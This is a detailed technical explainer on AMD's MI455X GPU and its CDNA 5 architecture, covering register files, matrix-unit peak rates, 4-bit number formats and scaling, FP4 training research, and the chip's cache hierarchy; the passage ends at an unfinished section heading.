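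AMD's compiler supports two ways to perform two calculations with one instruction. A packed instruction applies the same operation to two sets of numbers. LLVM's *AMDGPU* (2025), a change to the compiler's code, adds packed FP32 addition, multiplication and multiply-add for gfx1250. A dual-issue instruction combines two operations, which can differ. Mekhanoshin (2025), in *[AMDGPU] VOPD/VOPD3 changes for gfx1250*, adapts the compiler's dual-issue formats to gfx1250. Chips and Cheese describes the vector units as dual-issue but counts their peak in packed operations, at 512 FLOPS per WGP per cycle.

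The gains from the two methods evidently do not multiply, since the peak would be 629 TFLOPS if they did. A kernel that can use neither method is limited to 157 TFLOPS, or 79 TFLOPS if it also performs only additions.

The same formula with 16 lanes gives 157.3 TFLOPS, the FP32 figure StorageReview lists for the MI355X. The number of blocks and the clock speed are the same, so the wider vector units account for the entire increase.

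Moving vector work from 32 to 16 bits saves space in registers and memory but leaves the peak rate unchanged.

### Registers and occupancy

Registers are the small, very fast stores that hold the numbers a thread is working on. A vector register has one 4-byte slot for each thread in the wavefront. In CDNA 5, a wavefront can use up to 1,024 of them:

1,024 registers × 32 threads × 4 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KB

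That is the full register capacity of one vector unit, so a wavefront that uses all 1,024 registers has the unit to itself.

The MI355X also has 128 KB of registers per vector unit, but each register is twice as wide, with 64 slots, so only 512 fit. The MI455X has twice as many registers, each half as large. This is consistent with AMD's white paper, which says that AMD preserved the overall register capacity, and with its statement at Hot Chips, reported by ServeTheHome, that the number of vector registers per unit had doubled.

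AMD also says that the limit per thread rose from 256 registers to 1,024, but the older figure counts only general registers. According to Chips and Cheese, a wavefront on the older chips could also have 256 accumulation registers for the results of matrix operations. The total per thread has therefore doubled from 512, and software can now use all the registers for any purpose.

Shan and colleagues give the register capacity as 32 KB, a quarter of AMD's figure. They may have counted registers instead of bytes, since 1,024 × 32 is 32,768 four-byte values.

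Using more registers per wavefront lowers occupancy, the number of wavefronts the vector unit can switch between. When one wavefront waits for data from memory, the unit switches to another that is ready to run.

| Registers per thread | Wavefronts per vector unit | Threads per WGP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 2,048 |
| 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 256 | 4 | 512 |
| 512 | 2 | 256 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 128 |

AMD gives a maximum of 64 wavefronts per WGP, or 16 per vector unit. Before the launch, Chips and Cheese had inferred a limit of 20 per vector unit from the compiler code, but AMD's scalar register figures also support 16. Each wavefront gets 128 scalar registers of 4 bytes, and each vector unit has 8 KB of scalar register space, enough for exactly 16 wavefronts.

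The maximum number of wavefronts per compute block has doubled from 32 to 64. StorageReview considers this an advantage because the scheduler has more independent pieces of work to choose from. But each wavefront now has 32 threads instead of 64, so a full block still holds 2,048 threads, and each thread still has 64 registers.

The new arrangement is most useful at the other end of the table, where each thread uses many registers. Fast matrix kernels keep a large block of partial results in registers and repeatedly add to it. A block of 128 by 128 FP32 results takes up 64 KB, or 512 registers per thread in a single wavefront. That leaves room for only one more wavefront of the same size, so the programmer has to request data well before the kernel needs it. The Tensor Data Mover makes this easier by copying data while computation continues.

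RDNA 4 lets a running wavefront request more registers or give some back. Chips and Cheese found that the instruction for this does nothing on gfx1250, so a kernel has to reserve the maximum number of registers it will need from the start.

### The break with MI355X software

Programs compiled for the MI355X do not run on the MI455X. LLVM's guide puts the MI300X and the MI355X in one family, and developers can compile a generic version of a program to run on both. The MI455X belongs to a different family with its own instruction set.

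Code in a high-level language often only needs to be recompiled. The kernels that matter most for speed are harder to move because engineers have tuned them to one chip, and many hard-code a wavefront size of 64. For example, a 64-thread wavefront adds up one value from each thread in six steps. It first adds the upper 32 values to the lower 32, then keeps halving the group until one number is left. On the MI455X, the first step would refer to threads that are not in the wavefront.

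CDNA 5 also changes the instructions that make a wavefront wait for memory. CDNA 4 tracks all vector loads and stores with one counter, so a kernel that needs a loaded value may have to wait for an unrelated store. CDNA 5 has separate counters for loads, stores and newer kinds of transfer, which can avoid needless waiting. However, Mekhanoshin notes that the compiler does not automatically insert waits for Tensor Data Mover transfers, so programmers have to add them.

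The MI455X appears to support only 32-thread wavefronts natively. StorageReview writes that AMD dropped support for 64-thread wavefronts entirely, and Chips and Cheese found only a 32-thread mode. The LLVM compiler lists a 64-thread option for RDNA 4 chips but none for gfx1250. ServeTheHome reports that the MI455X can emulate 64-thread wavefronts, which might ease the transition. If so, the emulation probably depends on software that splits each group of 64 threads in two.

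Shan and colleagues point out that AMD now has to maintain and test separate kernels for the two generations, while Nvidia's Rubin uses an instruction set very similar to that of its predecessor, Blackwell. But Nvidia's counterpart to the wavefront, the warp, also has 32 threads, which XPU.pub expects to make it easier for developers to move from Nvidia to AMD. They would still have to translate their code, but could keep more of how it divides up the work.

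### Hopper's influence and RDNA's

Shan and colleagues go further and call the MI455X's instruction set a clone of the one in Nvidia's 2022 Hopper architecture. They cite the 32-thread wavefront, the simpler cache hierarchy and the Tensor Data Mover, which closely resembles a unit Nvidia introduced with Hopper.

The 32-thread wavefront is weak evidence for this. Nvidia has used 32-thread warps since 2006, and AMD adopted the same width for RDNA three years before Hopper. The 32-lane vector units, the separate memory counters and the name "work group processor" also come from RDNA. LLVM's guide lists gfx1250 under RDNA 4. HWCooling's *What can Instinct MI455X tell us about RDNA 5 GPUs?* places the design about halfway between RDNA 4 and its successor.

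The evidence for Hopper's influence is much stronger in the features that help WGPs work together. Software can now group sets of threads into clusters, place each cluster within one shader engine, and load the same data into several WGPs at once. Chips and Cheese matches these features to ones in Hopper.

On Nvidia's Hopper, four warps can work together on one large matrix operation. CDNA 5 runs each operation on a single wavefront, which Shan and colleagues suggest is possible because of its larger register allowance. AMD also kept packed FP32 arithmetic from earlier CDNA chips and left out RDNA's hardware for textures and ray tracing. The execution units are mainly RDNA's, while the way CDNA 5 moves and shares data between them most closely resembles Hopper's.

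### Starting a kernel

To launch a kernel, the command processor reads a request from a queue and divides the kernel's threads into workgroups, each of which runs on one WGP. The WGP reserves registers and local memory for the group and starts its wavefronts. If the next kernel needs the results, it has to wait until the last wavefront has finished and its data is visible to the other WGPs.

AMD has not said how much time its reworked command processor saves at startup or between kernels. Chips and Cheese reports that the new cache layout also saves time by removing the MI300 series' need to flush cached data at the end of a kernel to make it visible across the chip.

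These delays matter most when kernels are short, as they often are when a model generates text. If a model runs 600 kernels per token, with a gap of 2 microseconds after each, the gaps add up to 1.2 milliseconds. For the 200 GB model in the earlier example, which takes 8.6 milliseconds to read from memory, halving the gaps would save about 6% of the total time. If eight GPUs shared the same model evenly, each would read its part in 1.1 milliseconds, which is less than the 1.2 milliseconds taken by the gaps.

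## Matrix units and low-precision number formats

The MI455X's vector units reach at most 315 TFLOPS. The rest of its 40 PFLOPS comes from its matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. They work faster when each number has fewer bits, but a 4-bit number can take only 15 different values. Several changes in CDNA 5 make calculations with such coarse numbers more accurate.

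### What a matrix unit computes

A matrix instruction calculates D = A × B + C. On CDNA 5, A usually has 16 rows and K columns, B has K rows and 16 columns, and C and D are 16 × 16. For each of the 256 elements of D, the unit adds K products to the running total in C. One instruction therefore performs 2 × 16 × 16 × K operations.

Chips and Cheese found the depth K for each format in AMD's compiler code. K is 4 for 32-bit numbers, 32 for 16-bit floating-point numbers, 64 for 8-bit integers and 128 for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). An FP8 instruction therefore performs 65,536 operations.

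To multiply two FP8 matrices, A and B, each 4,096 by 4,096, software divides the result into 65,536 tiles. It runs 32 instructions for each tile, and each instruction covers the next 128 positions along the rows of A and down the columns of B. The MI355X has four matrix units in each compute block. If the MI455X does too, it has 1,024 in total, and each runs 2,048 of these instructions. At the peak rate, an instruction takes 8 cycles, so the whole multiplication takes 6.8 microseconds.

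Matrix units are efficient because they reuse each input many times. The FP8 instruction takes 4,096 numbers and performs 32,768 multiplications, so it uses each number 16 times. A vector unit has to fetch a new pair of inputs from its registers for every multiplication.

Larger tiles would increase this reuse. Shan and colleagues note that Nvidia has enlarged its tiles with every generation while AMD has barely changed them, which they take as a sign that AMD believes less in scaling. But small tiles waste less work on small jobs. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, each expert received 27 tokens, which fill 84% of two 16-row tiles but only 21% of one 128-row tile.

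### Peak rates by format

Each peak rate is the number of operations per WGP per clock cycle, multiplied by 256 WGPs and 2.4 GHz. The table compares the MI455X's dense rates with those of the MI355X, which has the same number of blocks and runs at the same clock speed.

| Format | MI455X, operations per WGP per clock | MI455X peak | MI355X, operations per compute unit per clock | MI355X peak | Change |
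|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 65,536 | 40.26 PFLOPS | 16,384 | 10.07 PFLOPS | 4× |
| MXFP6 | 32,768 | 20.13 PFLOPS | 16,384 | 10.07 PFLOPS | 2× |
| FP8, MXFP8 | 32,768 | 20.13 PFLOPS | 8,192 | 5.03 PFLOPS | 4× |
| FP16, BF16 | 8,192 | 5.03 PFLOPS | 4,096 | 2.52 PFLOPS | 2× |
| 8-bit integer | 8,192 | 5.03 POPS | 8,192 | 5.03 POPS | 1× |
| FP32 | 512 | 315 TFLOPS | 256 | 157 TFLOPS | 2× |
| FP64 | 8 | 4.9 TFLOPS | 128 | 78.6 TFLOPS | 1/16 |

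(POPS is the same unit as PFLOPS, but for integers. In its CDNA 4 white paper, AMD prints 16,834 operations for the MI355X's 4- and 6-bit formats, but only 16,384 gives the 10 PFLOPS on the same line once the other formats' arithmetic is applied.)

Arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster mainly because the multipliers are smaller. Multiplying two numbers with n significant bits takes about n² one-bit products, which is 121 for FP16, 16 for the common kind of FP8 and 4 for FP4. Throughput rises less steeply than these counts fall because the hardware must also align and add the products.

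On the MI355X, 6-bit numbers run as fast as 4-bit numbers and twice as fast as FP8. On the MI455X, they run at the same speed as FP8, so their only remaining advantage over it is that they take up less memory. The 8-bit integer rate is the same on both chips, which makes FP8 four times as fast as 8-bit integers on the MI455X.

### The fourfold claim and sparsity

Some tables list the MI355X at 10 PFLOPS at 8 bits. By that figure, the MI455X's 8-bit gain would be twofold, as CRN reported, rather than the fourfold AMD claims.

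The CDNA 4 white paper lists the MI355X at 5.0 PFLOPS for dense FP8 and 10 PFLOPS with sparsity, so the fourfold claim is correct for dense rates. The higher number could have come from a diagram in the same paper, which lists a rack of 128 MI355X chips at 1.28 exaFLOPS of FP8, or 10 PFLOPS per chip. A small note below the diagram reads "With Sparsity", and anyone who copies the figure without it overstates the chip's dense rate by a factor of two.

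AMD lists a gain from sparsity on the MI455X for only three formats: FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integer. Sparsity doubles the peak rate of each. The MI355X also has sparse rates for FP8, FP6 and FP4, up to 20 PFLOPS. For a 4-bit model pruned for the MI355X, the peak would therefore only double, from 20 to 40.3 PFLOPS.

Sparsity is less attractive on the MI455X than converting to FP8. Pruning a 16-bit model gives 10.1 PFLOPS at most, while converting the same model to FP8 gives 20.1 PFLOPS without removing any weights.

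### What happened to 64-bit arithmetic

The MI455X has a sixteenth of the MI355X's FP64 rate, so a simulation limited only by FP64 arithmetic that takes an hour on the MI355X would take about 16 hours on the MI455X.

AMD had already begun to reduce FP64 matrix throughput before the MI455X. The MI300X peaks at 163.4 TFLOPS, and the MI355X at less than half of that. Multiplying two FP64 numbers takes about 2,800 one-bit products because each number has 53 significant bits, and language models don't need that precision.

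Chips and Cheese found FP64 matrix instructions only for gfx1251, the compiler target of the MI430X. AMD's product page still lists a matrix FP64 rate for the MI455X, but it is the same 5 TFLOPS as the vector rate, so software probably does FP64 matrix multiplication on the vector units.

### The values a 4-bit number can take

Four bits allow 16 codes. E2M1, the format that MXFP4 and NVFP4 share, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit (also called a mantissa bit, hence the M). The exponent bits set a power of two, and the fraction bit determines whether the value is that power or 1.5 times that power. When both exponent bits are zero, the value is 0 or 0.5.

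| Exponent bits | Fraction bit 0 | Fraction bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

With the sign bit, each value can also be negative. Two codes represent zero, leaving 15 distinct values. The gaps between values grow with magnitude, so 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%.

A model's weights might all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which E2M1 can represent only zero. Software therefore divides the numbers into blocks, gives each block a scale, and stores each number divided by its block's scale. To recover a number, the hardware multiplies the stored value by the scale. In a matrix multiplication, it can add up the products of the stored values in two matching blocks before applying both scales to the sum, so the scales add little work.

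The scale takes up one byte per block:

- blocks of 32: 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value
- blocks of 16: 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per value

The earlier example of a model with 400 billion 4-bit weights left out the scales. Including them raises its size from 200 GB to 212.5 GB with blocks of 32 weights, or to 225 GB with blocks of 16. The limit for a single user falls from 116 tokens per second to about 110 or 104, respectively.

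### Three kinds of scale

The MX standard, which the Open Compute Project published in 2023, specifies blocks of 32 values for MXFP4 and E8M0 scales. All eight bits of an E8M0 scale are exponent bits, so the scale is always a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and E4M3 scales, which have three fraction bits and can take eight evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. The MI455X supports both block sizes, both scale formats, and a third scale format, E5M3.

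| Scale format | Smallest scale above zero | Largest scale | Choices from 1 up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E8M0 | 2^−127 | 2^127 | 1, 2 |
| E4M3 | 2^−9 (0.00195) | 448 | 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on to 2 |
| E5M3 | 2^−17 (0.0000076) | 61,440 | Same as E4M3 |

E4M3 has a sign bit, which a scale doesn't need because it is never negative. E5M3 uses that bit as a fifth exponent bit, which widens the range without making the steps finer. The limits for E5M3 come from *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026), where the U stands for "unsigned". *VisionMX* (2026), on 4-bit vision models, uses a version with twice the maximum value. AMD does not appear to have published the exact upper limit on the MI455X.

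### A block whose largest value is 7

Suppose a block contains the numbers 7, 2.6, 1.2 and 0.3. (A real block has 16 or 32.) The largest E2M1 value is 6, so the ideal scale for this block is 7/6, or about 1.17. With E8M0, software has to choose between 1 and 2, but E4M3 and E5M3 also allow 1.125.

| Original value | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 1.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
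| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Sum of squared errors | 1.24 | 1.29 | 0.26 |

With a scale of 1, 7 is out of range and becomes 6. With a scale of 2, it fits, but dividing by 2 gives 3.5, which lies between two codes, and the smallest number rounds to zero. The fractional scale turns 7 into 6.75 and reduces the total squared error by almost 80%, although 0.3 comes out slightly less accurate than with a scale of 1.

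This example favors fractional scales. If the largest value were 6, a scale of 1 would be ideal and E8M0 would lose nothing. The difference is smaller but still substantial on a real model. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) compares scale formats on weights from Llama 3.1 8B, in blocks of 16. Compared with unrounded scales, E4M3 raised the squared error by 10% on average and E8M0 by 40%.

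### When smaller blocks make the error worse

*Is Finer Better?* (Fasoli, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows that smaller blocks can be less accurate with E4M3 scales, even though each scale has to suit fewer numbers. In one set of weights from IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, reducing the block size from 16 to 8 increased the error in about a quarter of the blocks.

The cause is the lower end of E4M3's range. If the largest weight in a block is 0.02, the ideal scale is 0.00333. The nearest E4M3 scales are 0.00195 and 0.00391, so the closer one is 17% off. E5M3 still has full precision there, and its nearest scale, 0.00342, is 2.5% off. If the largest weight is below about 0.006, the E4M3 scale rounds to zero and the whole block is lost. Smaller blocks tend to have smaller maximums, so more of their scales fall at the low end of the range.

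NVFP4 avoids the problem by adding a second scale, a 32-bit number for the whole tensor (the full array of weights or intermediate results). Software uses it to rescale the tensor before dividing it into blocks. *SharQ* (2026) gives 2,688 as the usual target for the largest intermediate value. This is 448 × 6, the product of the largest values that E4M3 and E2M1 can represent.

Software can calculate the tensor scale for weights in advance. Intermediate results change with every prompt, so software has to either find the largest value in the whole tensor before converting any of it or rely on an estimate. A single extreme value can also push the scales of all the other blocks back toward the bottom of the range.

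Fasoli and colleagues proposed E5M3 to eliminate the tensor scale. They converted four models to 4 bits in blocks of 8 and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 16-bit original | E4M3 | E4M3 with tensor scale | E5M3, no tensor scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 62.5 | 32.4 | 44.9 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
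| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Bamba 9B v2 | 42.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 39.4 |

E5M3 alone did about as well as E4M3 with a tensor scale on three models and much better on Granite. Its main benefit is therefore that software can skip the tensor scale, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. All four models still scored two to eight points below their 16-bit originals. The MI455X's smallest block size is 16, where the problem is milder, although it already appeared in Granite at that size.

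AMD says E5M3 "improves accuracy in real workloads" but gives no measurements. Fasoli and colleagues expected the format to add very little hardware, because the circuits that multiply the fractions stay the same and only the exponent grows by one bit.

### Evidence that the MI455X runs NVFP4

AMD's product page lists a peak rate for MXFP4 but not for NVFP4, Nvidia's format. The evidence that the chip supports NVFP4 comes from AMD's software.

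Mekhanoshin (2025), in *[AMDGPU] gfx1250 v_wmma_ld_scale instructions*, added matrix instructions with scales to the LLVM compiler. Programmers can choose E8M0, E5M3 or E4M3 scales separately for each of the two input matrices. A variant called "Scale16" takes 64 bits of scales, where the ordinary instruction takes 32. These sizes match the two kinds of block. At a depth of 128, each row has either four blocks of 32, with four one-byte scales (32 bits), or eight blocks of 16, with eight (64 bits).

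Shan and colleagues found more direct evidence in AITER, AMD's library of tuned AI kernels. The library contains an NVFP4 matrix multiplication kernel compiled for gfx1250 and code that selects it when a model uses that format. The MI355X has no equivalent and supports only standard MXFP4 at 4 bits.

Together these are strong evidence that the matrix units can work on NVFP4's blocks directly. The new instructions appear to handle every part of the format except the tensor scale. That scale is the same for the whole tensor, so software can apply it afterward with one multiplication per result. AMD hasn't said whether blocks of 16 run at the full 40.3 PFLOPS.

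Support for NVFP4 matters because the format is fast becoming the default for 4-bit models, according to Shan and colleagues. An operator can load an NVFP4 model on the MI455X as it is, but must first convert it to MXFP4 or a larger format for the MI355X, which lowers accuracy or uses more memory.

Other software may take longer to add support. Triton is a widely used language for writing GPU kernels. The function list in its *AMD CDNA 5* documentation includes multiplication with scales, but the only scale format it mentions is E8M0, in the description of a function that expands 4- and 8-bit values.

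### The 4-bit lookup table

Developers can use 4-bit codes to represent values other than E2M1's 15. The new vector instructions for expanding compressed 4-bit values look up each code in a table and replace it with the number stored there. According to AMD, the results can be in FP4, FP6 or FP8.

A table for 4-bit codes has 16 entries, so a developer could place most of them close to zero, where most weights lie. The table also helps with models that store weights as 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. E2M1 has no code for 5 or 7, but FP8 can represent all 16 integers exactly. AMD lists no 4-bit integer rate for the MI455X, so the table may be the fastest way to run these models.

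If the table produces FP8, the multiplication runs at 20.1 PFLOPS instead of 40.3. The lower rate hardly matters when memory bandwidth limits the speed, since each weight still takes up only 4 bits in memory.

The conversion occupies the vector units. At full memory bandwidth, about 47 trillion 4-bit weights arrive per second, and the chip's 32,768 vector lanes can start about 79 trillion operations per second. Converting one weight at a time would use 59% of that capacity. If each lane converts eight weights at once, the number that fits in one register slot, the share falls to 7%. AMD has not said how many weights each instruction converts. Rubin has a related feature for 3-bit weights inside its matrix units.

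### Do fractional scales make FP4 training practical?

In its white paper, AMD claims that block-level fractional scaling "enables practical FP4 training" because it reduces the error compared with "full-tile scaling". That is a weak baseline, since the MI355X already has a scale for every block of 32 values. The new features are the fractional scales and the smaller blocks. They reduce the error, but it is much less certain that they make 4-bit training practical.

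Low-precision formats are harder to use for training than for running a finished model. The chip has to convert weights, intermediate results and gradients (the numbers that show how each weight should change) at every step, and small errors can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with that of the same model trained in BF16.

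Nvidia's recipe for NVFP4 training relies on several techniques besides fractional scales:

- Stochastic rounding: when a gradient of 2.3 has to become 2 or 3, software picks 3 with a probability of 30%. The average is then correct, whereas ordinary rounding would lose the 0.3 every time.
- A randomized Hadamard transform: software mixes groups of numbers to spread out extreme values. The group 8, 0, 0, 0 can become 4, 4, 4, 4, for example. If both matrices go through the same transform, their product stays the same.
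- Higher precision at the end: the last layers of the model stay in BF16.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tested which techniques are necessary. Training a model of 8 billion weights with all its layers in NVFP4 broke down after about 300 billion tokens, even with an improved recipe and NVFP4's fractional scales and blocks of 16. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, the model completed a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of the BF16 version. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights finished within 0.81% of the BF16 loss. Fractional scales, at least in the E4M3 format, are therefore not enough by themselves to keep training stable.

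Scales finer than powers of two may not be strictly necessary either. Standard MXFP4 has only power-of-two scales, yet *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) is subtitled "How We Closed the Gap to BF16". *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports that a 671-billion-weight model learned about as well with MXFP4 as with FP8. But Hopper GPUs have no 4-bit matrix units, so that result mainly concerns storing and sending data in 4 bits. MXFP4 has also caused problems on AMD's own chips. According to Hu and colleagues, *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) traced much of the failure there to converting the numbers used to compute the weight gradients.

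Hu and colleagues ran the best test of E5M3. They used 189 billion tokens to train the same 8-billion-weight design as Agrusa and colleagues. The Nvidia chips in their study don't support E5M3, so they emulated it in software. They tried it with Nvidia's full recipe and with a simpler one that omits the Hadamard transform and the BF16 layers and updates the tensor scale only once every 50 steps. E5M3's wide range makes the less frequent updates possible. The table shows the models' loss on text not used in training.

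| Scale format and recipe | Block size | Last layers | Loss | Gap to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 throughout | None | BF16 | 2.278 | None |
| E5M3, Nvidia's recipe | 16 | BF16 | 2.304 | 1.1% |
| E5M3, simpler recipe | 16 | 4-bit | 2.322 | 1.9% |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's recipe | 16 | BF16 | 2.326 | 2.1% |
| E5M3, simpler recipe | 32 | 4-bit | 2.337 | 2.6% |
| NVFP4, no transform | 16 | 4-bit | 2.455 | 7.7% |

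Without the BF16 layers and the transform, training with NVFP4 became unstable, with 205 loss spikes, while training with E5M3 stayed smooth. Blocks of 16 also did better than blocks of 32, which supports AMD's decision to add the smaller size.

But Hu and colleagues trained each version only once, and the simpler E5M3 recipe's loss was just 0.004 lower than NVFP4's. When they emulated the chip's arithmetic slightly differently, the E5M3 loss rose to 2.329 and NVFP4 came out ahead. They also stopped at 189 billion tokens, well before the all-NVFP4 model of Agrusa and colleagues broke down. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes does not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Nobody appears to have published a long E5M3 training run on the MI455X, which would not need emulation.

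The BF16 layers affect training time more on the MI455X than on Nvidia's chips, because the MI455X's 4-bit rate is eight times its BF16 rate. The ratio is four on the Nvidia GB200 that Hu and colleagues used. The next table gives estimated times for the matrix multiplications in training on the MI455X at peak rates, assuming that the last 15% of the layers do 15% of the arithmetic.

| Formats used | Time relative to FP8 throughout |
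|---|---|
| FP8 throughout | 1.00 |
| FP4, last 15% in BF16 | 1.03 |
| FP4, last 15% in FP8 | 0.58 |
| FP4 throughout | 0.50 |

With 15% of the work in BF16, 4-bit training would be no faster than plain FP8 training, which is already well established. To gain speed, developers would have to run the sensitive layers in FP8, or in 4-bit like the rest, as Hu and colleagues did with E5M3.

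## Caches and data movement inside the chip

The matrix units in one WGP take in 2,048 bytes per clock cycle when they multiply 8-bit numbers at full speed, but the chip's HBM4 memory can supply each WGP with only 38. To make up the difference, the chip has to fetch each number once and use it many times. It keeps copies in caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, and in the LDS, the memory in each WGP that software manages directly. In the MI455X, AMD rearranged the caches and added hardware that copies data into the LDS.

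### From memory to a matrix unit in the MI355X

When a compute unit in the MI355X needs a block of weights from a memory stack at the other end of the package, the hardware first checks the compute unit's 32 KB L1 cache, then the 4 MB L2 cache that all the compute units on the XCD share. If neither has the weights, the request goes down into the base die and across to the other base die, next to that memory stack.

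The request for weights then reaches the 256 MB Infinity Cache. AMD divided the cache into 128 slices of 2 MB, 16 for each memory stack, and each slice holds only data from its own stack. If the slice has no copy, the memory controller reads the weights from HBM. The weights travel back by the same route to the compute unit's LDS or to its registers, from which the matrix units take their inputs.

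AMD borrowed the Infinity Cache from its graphics chips to ease limits on memory bandwidth, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023). The XCDs also share this cache. When all eight XCDs need the same weights, each sends its own request and keeps its own copy in L2. Four of the eight requests cross the 5.5 TB/s link between the base dies.

### The shorter path in the MI455X

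In the MI455X, a request for weights that misses the WGP's own cache goes straight down from the XCD to the 96 MB L2 cache in the FCD. If the weights aren't there, the L2 fetches them from HBM beside either FCD and keeps a copy, which the other three XCDs on its FCD can then read. If all eight XCDs need the same weights, the chip fetches them from HBM twice, once for each FCD, and only one of those fetches crosses between the dies.

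| Level | MI355X capacity | MI355X peak bandwidth | MI455X capacity | MI455X peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| Infinity Cache | 256 MB | About 18 TB/s | None | None |
| L2 | 8 × 4 MB | About 39 TB/s | 2 × 96 MB | 54 TB/s |
| LDS | 256 × 160 KB | 157 TB/s | 256 × 320 KB | 315 TB/s |

(The LDS figures and the MI355X's L2 figure are bytes per cycle multiplied by the 2.4 GHz peak clock.)

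AMD removed one level of cache, but accounts differ on which one. XPU.pub writes that the Infinity Cache is gone, while ServeTheHome writes that the Infinity Cache has replaced the old L2. The new cache is in the base die, where the Infinity Cache was, but it works like an L2. It belongs to the XCDs above it, and Chips and Cheese reports that it can hold data from any address in the GPU's memory.

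An unchanged Infinity Cache would have done little for the new chip's bandwidth, because at about 18 TB/s it would have been slower than the HBM4 behind it.

### Larger L2, less cache in total

AMD lists "larger caches" among the improvements in its CDNA 5 white paper and compares the 192 MB of L2 with the previous generation's 32 MB, a sixfold increase. The comparison leaves out the Infinity Cache. The MI355X has 288 MB of L2 and Infinity Cache together, so the total has fallen by a third. ServeTheHome found the cut surprising because AMD had also moved the base dies to a much newer manufacturing process.

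The smaller total doesn't necessarily make programs slower. If all the XCDs repeatedly read the same 60 MB of data, the MI355X reads most of it from the Infinity Cache, because each L2 holds only 4 MB. In the MI455X, the data fits in both L2 caches and can arrive at up to 54 TB/s. With 150 MB, the MI355X can still use its Infinity Cache, but the MI455X has to fetch much of the data from HBM4. That memory has more bandwidth than the MI355X's Infinity Cache, but reading it takes longer and uses more energy.

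### Did cache bandwidth rise 1.5 or 3 times?

Each FCD's L2 delivers 27 TB/s of bandwidth, so the two together deliver 54 TB/s, three times the 18 TB/s of the entire old Infinity Cache. ServeTheHome reports this threefold increase, which is the correct comparison for the whole chip. XPU.pub reports an increase of 1.5 times, which is the ratio for only one FCD's L2.

The layout of the two caches supports this. Each of the Infinity Cache's 128 slices can deliver 64 bytes per cycle, for a total of 18 TB/s at 2.2 GHz. The new L2 has 192 blocks of 1 MB, 1.5 times as many. If each block delivers 128 bytes per cycle at the same clock, the total is 54 TB/s. AMD does not give the width or clock of the new blocks, but the match suggests that each is twice as wide as an Infinity Cache slice.

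For data that was already in the MI355X's L2, bandwidth has risen only about 1.4-fold, not by either of those figures, because that cache could already deliver about 39 TB/s across the eight XCDs. The peak 8-bit arithmetic rate has quadrupled, so to keep the matrix units busy, software now has to perform about 373 8-bit operations for each byte it reads from L2, up from 128.

### Two separate cache domains

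A WGP can use only the L2 on its own FCD, whereas a compute unit in the MI355X could reach the Infinity Cache in either base die. AMD told ServeTheHome that it made the change to improve atomic operations and reduce the work of keeping the caches in sync.

An atomic operation reads a value, changes it and writes it back without interference from other threads. For example, programs use atomic operations to update a counter that determines which piece of work each WGP does next. In the MI355X, eight L2 caches could each have a copy of that counter, and the chip had to prevent any XCD from using an outdated one. In the MI455X, the four XCDs on an FCD share one L2, so their atomic operations can all run there. If both halves of the chip use the counter, the hardware has to coordinate two caches instead of eight.

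The shared L2 also helps explain why the MI455X no longer needs the MI300 series' flush at the end of a kernel. In the older chips, a result could remain in the L2 of the XCD that produced it, where the other XCDs could not read it. In the MI455X, four XCDs share one L2, so all four can read a result once it reaches that cache. AMD does not appear to have explained how a result written to one L2 replaces an old copy in the other.

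The drawback is that when both halves use the same data, each L2 stores its own copy, so the two caches can hold as little as 96 MB of distinct data. For example, if a program repeatedly reads 120 MB of weights, they all fit when each half of the chip works on a different 60 MB. But when both halves need all 120 MB, neither L2 can hold them, and the chip has to keep fetching weights from HBM.

Duplication can also waste memory bandwidth. Because a WGP can't read the other FCD's L2, each half has to fetch its own copy of any shared data from HBM. If both halves read every weight, the chip processes the weights at no more than about 11.7 TB/s, half its memory bandwidth. In the MI355X, the Infinity Cache could supply the second copy. When a model generates text, software can avoid most of this duplication by giving each half different rows of the weight matrix. Both halves still need the vector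 that the weights multiply, but for one token it is only a few kilobytes.

The link between the FCDs has a bandwidth of about 14 TB/s, counting both directions, roughly 2.5 times the MI355X's 5.5 TB/s. When the GPU runs as a single unit, it presumably spreads addresses evenly across all the memory stacks, as the MI355X does. About half of what each FCD reads would then cross the link. At full memory bandwidth, that is 5.8 TB/s in each direction, or 11.7 TB/s in total, which the link can carry using about five-sixths of its capacity.

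Operators can avoid most of this traffic by dividing the GPU at startup into two partitions, each with four XCDs and 216 GB of memory. AMD says the equivalent setting on the MI355X keeps memory traffic within one base die, which improves latency, bandwidth and power consumption. But a model that needs more than 216 GB does not fit in one partition.

### LDS and vector cache

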